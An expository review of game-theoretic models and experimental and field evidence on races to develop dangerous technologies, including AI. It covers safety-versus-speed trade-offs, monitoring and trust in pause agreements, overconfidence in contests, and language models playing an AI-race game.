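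Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the chance of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. If deploying the most capable version available carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent, both states hold back, at least until the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, only the laggard holds back. Below 17 per cent, both deploy their most capable version at once. A small improvement in safety can thus push the states into a race they would otherwise have avoided. This effect, called risk compensation, weakens as the technology becomes safer still, and further improvements eventually reduce the danger.

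A gap in capability therefore does not guarantee safety, even when both sides can see it. To decide whether to narrow the gap, an outsider needs to know how much the laggard minds losing and how much it could achieve with what it already has. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest transfers that would give weak laggards a reason to stay out of the race, which would work best for states too far behind to gamble effectively.

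### More competitors

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams always increase the danger under no information and under public information. Under private information, they increase it when capability matters little and reduce it when capability matters a lot. With private information and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent at µ = 1, where µ measures how much capability matters. At µ = 10, it lowers the chance from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak. If capabilities are public, the same change at µ = 10 raises the chance from 9.7 to 21.9 per cent, because the two best of five teams are more likely to be close.

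Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a similar danger among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

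When the number of firms exceeds a critical value, they keep racing even though they would all expect to lose from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris summary (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. Below the critical value, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra resources on precautions, but above that value the effect on safety reverses.

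Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market and help in a crowded one. The model also implies that if a firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals will slow down in response.

### When a disaster is worse than losing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with an enmity of 1 mind a disaster and a rival's victory equally, so the model does not cover disasters that are worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1 and put no upper limit on C, the cost of losing control of superintelligence. Their states also choose between two options rather than from a continuous range of safety levels. They can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time if the racing state wins.

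If two states are level, losing to a rival is worth nothing and m is 10, both states race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. More luck lowers both thresholds. At m = 5, a mutual pause becomes stable when C reaches about 0.8, and pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does when C reaches about 2.2.

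A gap in capability has mixed effects here as well. If one state leads by 0.2 and m is 10, the leader is willing to pause whatever the cost of losing control (C), as long as the laggard does too. But the laggard gains more from racing than it would at parity, and it races unless C is at least 3.6. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The laggard then wins about 38 per cent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. That is lower than the 15 per cent if both states raced, but higher than the zero that two equally capable states could reach if they trusted each other.

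The states in this model know the exact gap between their capabilities. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, citing Armstrong and colleagues, that uncertainty about the gap would make a mutual pause easier to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues' model only partly supports this. In that model, hiding the gap makes a race safer when enmity and µ are high, but can make it more dangerous at lower enmity, because a state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to allow for the chance that its rival is weak and reckless.

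## Experiments and field evidence on cutting corners

In most models of dangerous races, competitors give up the most safety when they are weak or nearly level. To find out whether people behave this way, researchers have paid volunteers to play a simple race and have examined records of real competitions. In some of these contests everyone can see everyone's position, and in others nobody can. None of the main studies compares the two, so they don't show whether secrecy makes a race safer.

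### A race game with visible positions

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

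An unsafe choice earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in the same round, whatever the rival did. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only players who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

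The table shows the average points that a player who always makes the same choice would earn against a rival who does likewise.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it is not an equilibrium for both players always to choose safe. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses safe, a player who chooses unsafe once wins by half a step with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so she expects 99 points instead of 59. Against a rival who always chooses unsafe, she does better to lose on purpose by choosing safe once and unsafe otherwise. She then finishes half a step behind, avoids any risk of a setback and earns 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 if she ties.

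After each round, both players saw the other's choice, steps, points and accumulated risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the rate was 56 per cent in both groups. They also measured each person's general willingness to take risks by having them choose between six gambles before the race, but this measure did not predict unsafe choices.

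They added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, this group played months after the others, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other groups. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant.

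### Did falling behind make players less safe?

The strongest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In one regression, a rival's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round, raising a typical player's probability of doing so from about 46 to 67 per cent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which could also produce this pattern. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance allows for this. In it, the effect of a rival's last choice on a player who has just chosen safe is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

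The effect of position is less clear than the paper's title suggests, because it depends on what the two players did in the previous round. The next table uses the coefficients of the fullest regression to show how often a player would choose unsafe when one step behind, if she would choose it half the time when level.

| Choices in the previous round | Chance of an unsafe choice, one step behind |
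|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% |
| Only the rival unsafe | 52% |
| Only the player unsafe | 46% |
| Both unsafe | 45% |

The estimate for the first row is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. When the regression assumes that position has the same effect whatever happened in the previous round, players who are ahead are slightly more likely to choose unsafe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

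Part of the difficulty is that players can get ahead only by choosing unsafe more often than their rivals, so the leaders are often people who were inclined to take risks from the start. This could hide a real effect of falling behind. An experimenter could separate that effect from the players' inclination to take risks by giving some players a random head start.

Fernández Domingos and Han found all the patterns involving position and the rival's last choice in exploratory analyses, after their planned tests had failed. The stakes were small, with a £2 prize on top of a fixed £2 payment for about 20 minutes. In most models of dangerous races, a disaster harms everyone, but the setback in this experiment did not. A player who was sure to lose could choose unsafe in every remaining round and keep the extra points, without fearing an accident caused by either player.

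Experimenters could use the same game to test whether hiding positions makes a difference, by hiding the rival's steps and choices from half of the pairs. But the share of unsafe choices varies between players with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so they would need about 360 players in each half, more than the whole experiment had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. They would need even more if players who are paired together behave alike.

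### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play this game. Each model played against copies of itself and was given the state of the race in its instructions, so positions were visible here too. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent.

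The next table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk of a setback. The first row gives the predictions that Pham and colleagues calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that earn more.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
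| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

People and the two OpenAI models responded to risk much less than the theory predicts. The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, but far more gradually than predicted. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the predicted sharp switch from unsafe to safe. It chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

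People also varied far more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races of people and models into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 and 93 per cent of those by Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two, both of which began with a safe round. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices at nearly the same average rate as people, but in different sequences. A simulation that used one of these models in place of people could therefore match the average rate of unsafe choices and still misjudge how often a race turns reckless.

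For people and Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last choice was the best predictor of a player's next choice. For GPT-5-nano, the gap in steps mattered most. In races between three, four or five copies of GPT-5-nano, leaders chose the unsafe option 20 per cent of the time and players in last place 33 per cent. This fits the idea that falling behind makes competitors less careful. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85 per cent of the time whatever its position.

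The pattern for GPT-5-nano reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks. Leaders then chose the unsafe option 63 per cent of the time, and players in last place 50 per cent. Pham and colleagues suspect this is the selection problem again, because copies that often choose the unsafe option tend to become leaders. Across the models they tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the wording mattered much more than position.

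It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but it correctly worked out the state of the race after a new round only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models' choices may therefore reflect a considered strategy, errors in tracking the race, or a habit of preferring an option labelled "safe".

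### Weightlifters who can see their rank

Professional athletes compete for much higher stakes than £2. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies weightlifting at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. The data cover 3,763 athletes and 41,550 observations, each of one athlete at one stage of a competition.

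Each lifter has six attempts and must announce the weight before each one. A heavier weight improves the score more if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. The announcement therefore shows how much risk the lifter chose, separately from how well the lift went. A public board shows every attempt and its result.

Lifters in sixth place announced 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first place, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. The extra weight shrank further down the ranking, and lifters below seventeenth place took no more risk than leaders. Unlike a lifter in twentieth place, one just behind the medal places has a good chance of catching up by taking a risk. Stafford and colleagues predicted a similar pattern for technology races, with states slightly behind the leaders most tempted to cut corners.

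This is better evidence about position than the race game, because Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks within one competition. On average, an athlete's best and worst ranks in a competition were 6.4 places apart. But a lifter who attempts too much mainly harms his own result, so the study doesn't show that the risks trailing competitors take endanger others.

Leaders also performed worse. At the same announced weight, a lifter in sixth place was at least 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the same lifter in first place, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. They conclude that disclosing rankings holds leaders back. They inferred this from differences between ranks, because the board was always visible and they had no competitions with hidden rankings for comparison.

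*Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined a natural experiment in which professional teams began a two-stage contest from unequal positions. Theory predicted that teams that were behind would take more risks in the last stage because they had little to lose, but the results did not support this.

### Scientists who can't see their rivals' progress

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and rival teams usually learn of each other's progress only when one publishes. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this secrecy to study how competition affects the quality of research. Their data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the study period. The archive scores the quality of each structure by how well it fits the experimental data, regardless of the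 protein's importance or the scientists' fame.

In their model, a scientist decides how long to work before publishing. Let Q(m) be the quality of the result after m years, g the chance that a rival is working on the same protein, and s the credit that the second team gets as a share of the first team's. The rival is equally likely to have started at any time up to Δ years before or after the scientist, and r is the rate at which she discounts future credit. If both choose the same m, it satisfies

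Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g·(1 − s)/(Δ·(2 − g·(1 − s)))

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from a little more work. The right side is the proportional loss from waiting longer for credit and being more likely to come second. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21 per cent fewer citations, which suggests that s is 0.79. Suppose also that Q(m) is 1 − e^(−m), r is 20 per cent a year and Δ is half a year.

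| Chance of a rival | Years of work | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 76% |
| 100% | 1.2 | 70% |

When a rival is certain to exist, teams shorten their work by a third, even though the second team still gets most of the credit.

More important proteins attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work. To test this, Hill and Stein used features known before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about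 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Adjusting for the possibility that important proteins are harder to solve made little difference to the results. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, which aim to cover a wide variety of proteins and publish only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists. If difficulty explained the results, the quality of these groups' work should fall just as much for important proteins, but it fell less.

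In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers from several fields believed they faced. Those who expected strong competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. Because the variation was random, this is evidence that the threat of competition caused the difference, but the survey records only what researchers said they would do.

All this evidence comes from races in which competitors cannot see each other's progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory predicts that scientists would rush even more if they could see that a rival was close to publishing, but Hill and Stein had no such races to compare. Hill and Stein's results show that competitors cut corners when they merely suspect that they have a rival, even without any sign that they are behind.

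The damage was mostly temporary, because later teams solved many of the same proteins again and recovered most of the lost quality. But a better structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since the archive opened in 1971.

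## Stopping a dangerous race when a rival's restraint is seen late or not trusted

In most models of dangerous races, each competitor chooses its level of safety once. But a real race can last for years, and the competitors can end it at any time if each expects the others to stop too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and work out what a firm must see and believe about its rival before it will stop.

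### The ceiling when firms see each other stop

In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's yearly profit rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing, and the risk depends only on the more advanced firm's level. The firms care about their own lost profits, not about harm to anyone else.

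Suppose one firm has stopped and a second is deciding whether to go on. If the second firm stops, it keeps its present profit forever. If it advances a little further, its future profits grow at some proportional rate, but it risks losing them all at the hazard rate. It should go on as long as the growth rate exceeds the hazard rate.

Now suppose the firms are level. The ceiling is the technology level at which a firm would no longer raise its profits faster than the hazard rate by advancing while its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh proved that neither firm goes past the ceiling if each immediately sees when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If both kept advancing, neither would gain a lead and the danger would keep growing.

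Either the firms stop together at the ceiling, or one stops first and the other stops later but still below the ceiling. They can't agree to stop together below the ceiling, because each would want to go on a little longer and take the lead. The race also has a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a market by the logistic rule, with decisiveness m, and the market is worth more to a firm with better technology. If the market's value grows at a rate of 0.3 a year, a firm that advances while a level rival stands still raises its profits at a rate of 0.3 + m/2. If the hazard rate is 0.2 a year at the start and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, the firms reach the ceiling after

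t = 2.5·ln((0.3 + m/2)/0.2)

years.

| Decisiveness m | Best common stopping time for both | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 22% |
| 1 | 1.0 years | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 78% |
| 2 | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 4.7 years | 94% |

If the firms could bind themselves to a common stopping time, they would choose one year whatever m is, because joint progress doesn't change how they divide the market. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculated, they instead race to the ceiling when m is 1. When m is 2, one firm stops early and the other stops short of the ceiling. Rivalry can therefore make a disaster much more likely even when neither firm hides anything.

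### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The news arrives at a rate of ω per year, so the average delay is 1/ω years. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of a = 0.5 per year and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of b = 0.25 per year. The hazard rate is constant at λ = 0.6, and the firms discount future profits at r = 0.3 per year. Because λ is greater than a, the firms are already at the ceiling, and both would stop immediately if each could see the other's actions without delay.

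If both firms stop, each expects 1/r = 3.33 times its current yearly profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each expects 1/(r + λ − a + b) = 1.54 times. A firm that stops without its rival ever noticing expects only 1/(r + λ + b) = 0.87 times, because it keeps losing ground and the danger remains. The next table shows what a firm expects if its rival eventually notices that it has stopped, and what it expects if the rival stops first and the firm keeps racing until it finds out.

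| Average delay | Firm stops first | Firm stops second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.31 | 2.82 |
| 2 years | 1.62 | 2.96 |
| 1 year | 2.02 | 3.10 |
| 1 month | 3.12 | 3.31 |

With a four-year delay, a firm that expects its rival to race until it hears news does better to race too, since 1.54 is more than 1.31. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, although both firms would gain if they stopped together, which is also an equilibrium. Endless racing stops being an equilibrium when the average delay is shorter than

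(λ − a + b)/(r·a)

which is 2.3 years here. Firms can tolerate longer delays if the technology is more dangerous, because racing is then worth less. If they are impatient, they need faster news. In Fudenberg and Koh's own illustration, where λ is 1 and r is 0.1, the limit is 15 years.

When the delay is below the limit, a firm does better by stopping first than if both race forever. It does better still by stopping second, because it gains a lead before it learns that its rival has stopped. The firms are then in a war of attrition, which is usually short because the gain from stopping second is smaller when the delay is shorter. With an average delay of a month, that gain is worth 0.19 of a year's profit, about what each firm loses if both race for two more months.

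Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to calculate an upper limit on how far the race can overshoot the ceiling. With these numbers, the average overshoot is at most three months if the average delay is a week, and at most 11 days if it is a day. This limit holds even in the worst equilibrium, so the actual overshoot may be much smaller. Their formula gives no limit when the average delay is longer than about five weeks, although the race still ends eventually in every equilibrium if the delay is below 2.3 years.

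### When the rival may never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival will stop when it has good reason to. Suppose instead that a firm may be a type that never stops, like the stubborn players in a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can end the race in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that its rival will follow. Its payoff is then the amount in the middle column of the last table if the rival is rational, and only 0.87 if not. Or both can stop at a moment that each expects, such as today. Each is then tempted to race on until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes two years on average, racing on until then lowers a firm's payoff by 0.37 if its rival has stopped (from 3.33 to 2.96) and raises it by 0.67 if its rival never will (from 0.87 to 1.54).

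The next table shows how likely a rival must be to be rational before each way of stopping is worthwhile.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 57% | Never worthwhile |
| 2 years | 64% | 90% |
| 1 year | 74% | 58% |
| 6 months | 83% | 43% |
| 1 month | 96% | 30% |

Faster news of a rival's stopping makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But firms also lose less by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, so they need more trust to stop together.

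Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones:

- If trust is too low for either way of stopping, rational firms race for ever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- If trust is high enough to stop together but not to stop first, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop.
- If trust is high enough to stop first, two rational firms may still race for ever, but the probability of this is at most the square of (the odds needed to stop first divided by the actual odds that a rival is rational).

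Detecting a rival's restraint sooner can first rule out early stopping and then make it possible again. Suppose trust is 60 per cent. With an average delay of four years, the firms can stop together. If better monitoring cuts the delay to two years, each firm prefers to wait for confirmation, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If the delay falls to one year, it becomes worthwhile for one firm to stop first, and the other follows when it hears the news. The chance that two rational firms race for ever may still be as high as 87 per cent, but with a delay of one month it is at most 8 per cent.

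In Fudenberg and Koh's own illustration, the same reversal occurs when trust is about 8 per cent. Stopping together fails once the delay is shorter than 2.3 years, and stopping first works only when the delay is below about 7 months. At that level of trust, though, both firms are rational less than 1 per cent of the time, and a single firm that never stops makes disaster certain, so the reversal hardly changes the overall chance of disaster. It matters more in the example with 60 per cent trust, where both firms are rational 36 per cent of the time.

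### Slowing down instead of stopping

These results assume that a firm can't restart and that the risk ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a ceiling of this kind disappears if firms can resume, because a firm may then race on to answer a rival's threat to restart. They also consider a risk that remains after everyone has stopped, for example because existing systems stay dangerous. A firm that stops is still exposed to the risk it has already created, so it considers only how much more risk it would add by continuing. If the hazard rate is high but no longer rising, neither firm ever stops. Raising the hazard rate by the same amount at every level makes the race longer, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have little left to protect.

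In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down, pause and resume development, choosing any speed between 0 and 1. They wrote the paper after Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, so a pause removes the risk once safety has caught up.

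Suppose profits and discounting are as before, g is 0.5, and the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of a − b = 0.25 a year. If both pace themselves to stay on the threshold, their profits grow at half that rate and they face no risk. Pacing is therefore better for both if the hazard rate is above 0.125.

Below 0.125, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. Between 0.125 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 0.25, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would do better to slow down for a while. It would give up 0.25 a year in profit growth but avoid a greater risk. Faster safety research lowers both limits, to 0.05 and 0.1 at g = 0.8.

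Restraint also depends on the firms' starting capabilities. If these are already far above the safety threshold, a pause would have to last so long that the leader would rather keep racing.

The firms can see each other's capabilities in this version. But AI companies often have internal models that are better than those they have released. Suppose each firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. Both firms pace themselves, but if either sees that the other has sped up, it races from then on. A firm that breaks the arrangement can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, and its rival never makes up the lost ground. Using the formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one can work out the longest lag at which pacing survives:

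| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. A firm then has little to lose from racing, so even a short head start is tempting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag before each firm sees what its rival is doing, by reporting on models before their release. In this theoretical model, a shorter lag never makes restraint harder, because both firms are known to be rational and neither needs to check whether its rival would ever stop.

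Even prompt news is useful only if there is time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a research pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes research can move faster the longer the pause has lasted. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up, but two years later it would need less than 6. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

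In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last about 25 months. All of these pauses are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case. The exact lengths depend on payoffs and growth rates that Gan assumed for illustration.

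### How a few hostile types can start an arms race

In the model of trust, two rational firms would almost certainly stop if each were 99 per cent sure that the other was rational. With an average delay of a month, the chance that they race for ever would be less than one in 50,000. However, Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found conditions under which an equally small doubt makes an arms race certain.

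In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all governments would most like neither side to arm, but would rather arm than be caught unarmed. A few are hostile and arm whatever the other side does. The rest arm only if they think the other side is likely enough to arm, and they differ in how likely that must be. Each government knows only its own type.

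Suppose 1 per cent of governments are hostile, and the others' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Every government knows that its rival arms with a probability of at least 1 per cent, so those with thresholds below 1 per cent arm too. This raises the probability to 1.99 per cent, so governments with thresholds below that arm as well, and so on. After about 70 rounds of this reasoning, half of all governments arm, and the process ends only when all of them do. Governments can follow the whole argument before they act, so the only equilibrium is an immediate arms race.

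The argument requires some governments to be almost as ready to arm as the hostile ones. If every other government would arm only when it saw at least a 20 per cent chance that its rival would, the reasoning stops at the first round, and there is an equilibrium in which only the hostile 1 per cent arm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all rational firms are alike, so fear can't spread from one type to the next. Their firms can also watch and respond to each other, while Baliga and Sjöström's governments decide only once. The bleaker result therefore fits best when competitors vary widely in their willingness to hold back and must commit before they see what their rivals do.

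Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can prevent the arms race even though nobody can enforce a promise and every government has a reason to claim to be peaceful, since it wants its rival to stay unarmed. In their model, a very tough government always arms, a normal one arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will, and a fairly tough one wants to do whatever its rival does. The very tough and normal types send a friendly message because they mainly want their rival not to arm. The fairly tough type sends a hostile message because it would rather know what its rival will do, even if the message makes the rival more likely to arm.

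The friendly messages then come mostly from normal governments, and governments that exchange them can usually stay unarmed. If hostile governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. Talk works because nearly all governments prefer mutual restraint to arming alone. It would not work if each government wanted to arm whatever its rival did. For the same reason, talk would not help Fudenberg and Koh's firms agree to stop together below the ceiling.

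Expecting a rival to be aggressive doesn't always make a competitor more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that it does when losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the competitor more inclined to back down.

### Hidden conduct and hidden strength

In all these models, competitors may not know what a rival is doing or what it wants, but they know how strong it is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms advance at the same maximum speed, and Baliga and Sjöström's governments differ only in their willingness to arm. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, strength may be unknown, and revealing it can make the race more dangerous.

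In practice, it is hard to reveal a laboratory's conduct without also revealing its strength. If a laboratory publishes its latest test results, its rivals learn both that it is still advancing and how far it has got. This helps them sustain a pause but, without one, may tempt a close rival to give up more safety. An inspector who confirmed only that a laboratory had kept to an agreed limit would reveal its conduct but much less about its strength. That may also make the agreement easier to accept, since countries often refuse inspections for fear of exposing military secrets. Gan's estimates leave out this drawback of monitoring, so they probably overstate how long a pause between rival states could last.

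## Overconfidence and mistaken beliefs about relative strength

So far, competitors have often been uncertain about their rivals, but they have known how likely each kind of rival is. Such a competitor still misjudges many individual rivals, but her errors cancel out on average, whereas a biased competitor's errors do not.

Overconfidence is harder to detect than it seems, because most people can believe that they are probably better than the median without being biased. Suppose half of all drivers are good and never crash, and the other half crash in one year out of two. After a year, three-quarters of drivers have not crashed, and each of them should think there is a two-in-three chance that they are good. In a survey, three-quarters of drivers would therefore say that they are probably in the better half. In 2011 the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed that many findings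 of overconfidence do not rule out this kind of unbiased reasoning.

### A mistaken player in the lottery contest

A sister and brother compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 1. Her unit cost is 1, and she knows this but is wrong about his. She chooses the effort that would be her equilibrium effort if she were right. Her brother knows his own cost, foresees her mistake and chooses his best response.

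| Brother's true cost | What she believes | Sister's effort | Brother's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (correct) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.249 | 0.471 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.222 | 0.249 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 2 (correct) | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.104 | 0.354 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.160 | 0.123 | 0.283 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 (correct) | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.457 | 0.707 |

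If her brother is her equal but she thinks he is half or twice as strong as he is, her effort falls from 1/4 to 2/9, because she expects either to win easily or to lose. If he is half as strong as she is but she thinks they are equal, her effort rises from 2/9 to 1/4.

Mistakes that make the contest seem more even than it is raise effort, and mistakes that make it seem less even lower effort. This holds for total effort as well as the sister's own. Her brother's best response to her effort x brings the total to √(x/c), where c is his true cost, so if he cuts back when she adds effort, he cuts back by less than she adds.

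A player can also be wrong about which of the two is stronger. If the brother's cost is 2 and the sister thinks it is 1/2, her effort is 2/9, the same as if she knew the truth. A player who knows her own cost chooses effort whose total cost is p(1 − p) times the prize, where p is the chance of winning she expects. This amount is highest at p = 1/2 and is the same at 1/3 as at 2/3.

The effects are small unless the mistake is large. If the siblings are equal, a twofold misjudgement lowers total effort by 6 per cent and a fourfold one by 20 per cent.

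### Mistakes that pay

A favourite can gain by underestimating her relative strength. In the fifth row of the table, the sister overrates her brother and works harder than she needs to. He expects this and works less, so her payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.457. If he didn't know about her mistake, he would keep his effort at 1/9, and her payoff would fall to 0.442. She gains only because he knows that her mistake commits her to working hard.

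An underdog who believes she is as strong as her brother is worse off. In the last row, her extra effort makes her stronger brother work harder too, and her payoff falls from 0.111 to 0.104. Both mistakes would help an organiser who wants more total effort.

### Overrating oneself and underrating the rival

Economists disagree about whether overconfidence makes people try harder, partly because they use the word for different mistakes. Ando (2004), in *Overconfidence in Economic Contests*, compared overrating one's own ability with underrating a rival's and concluded that only overrating one's own ability always makes competitors more aggressive.

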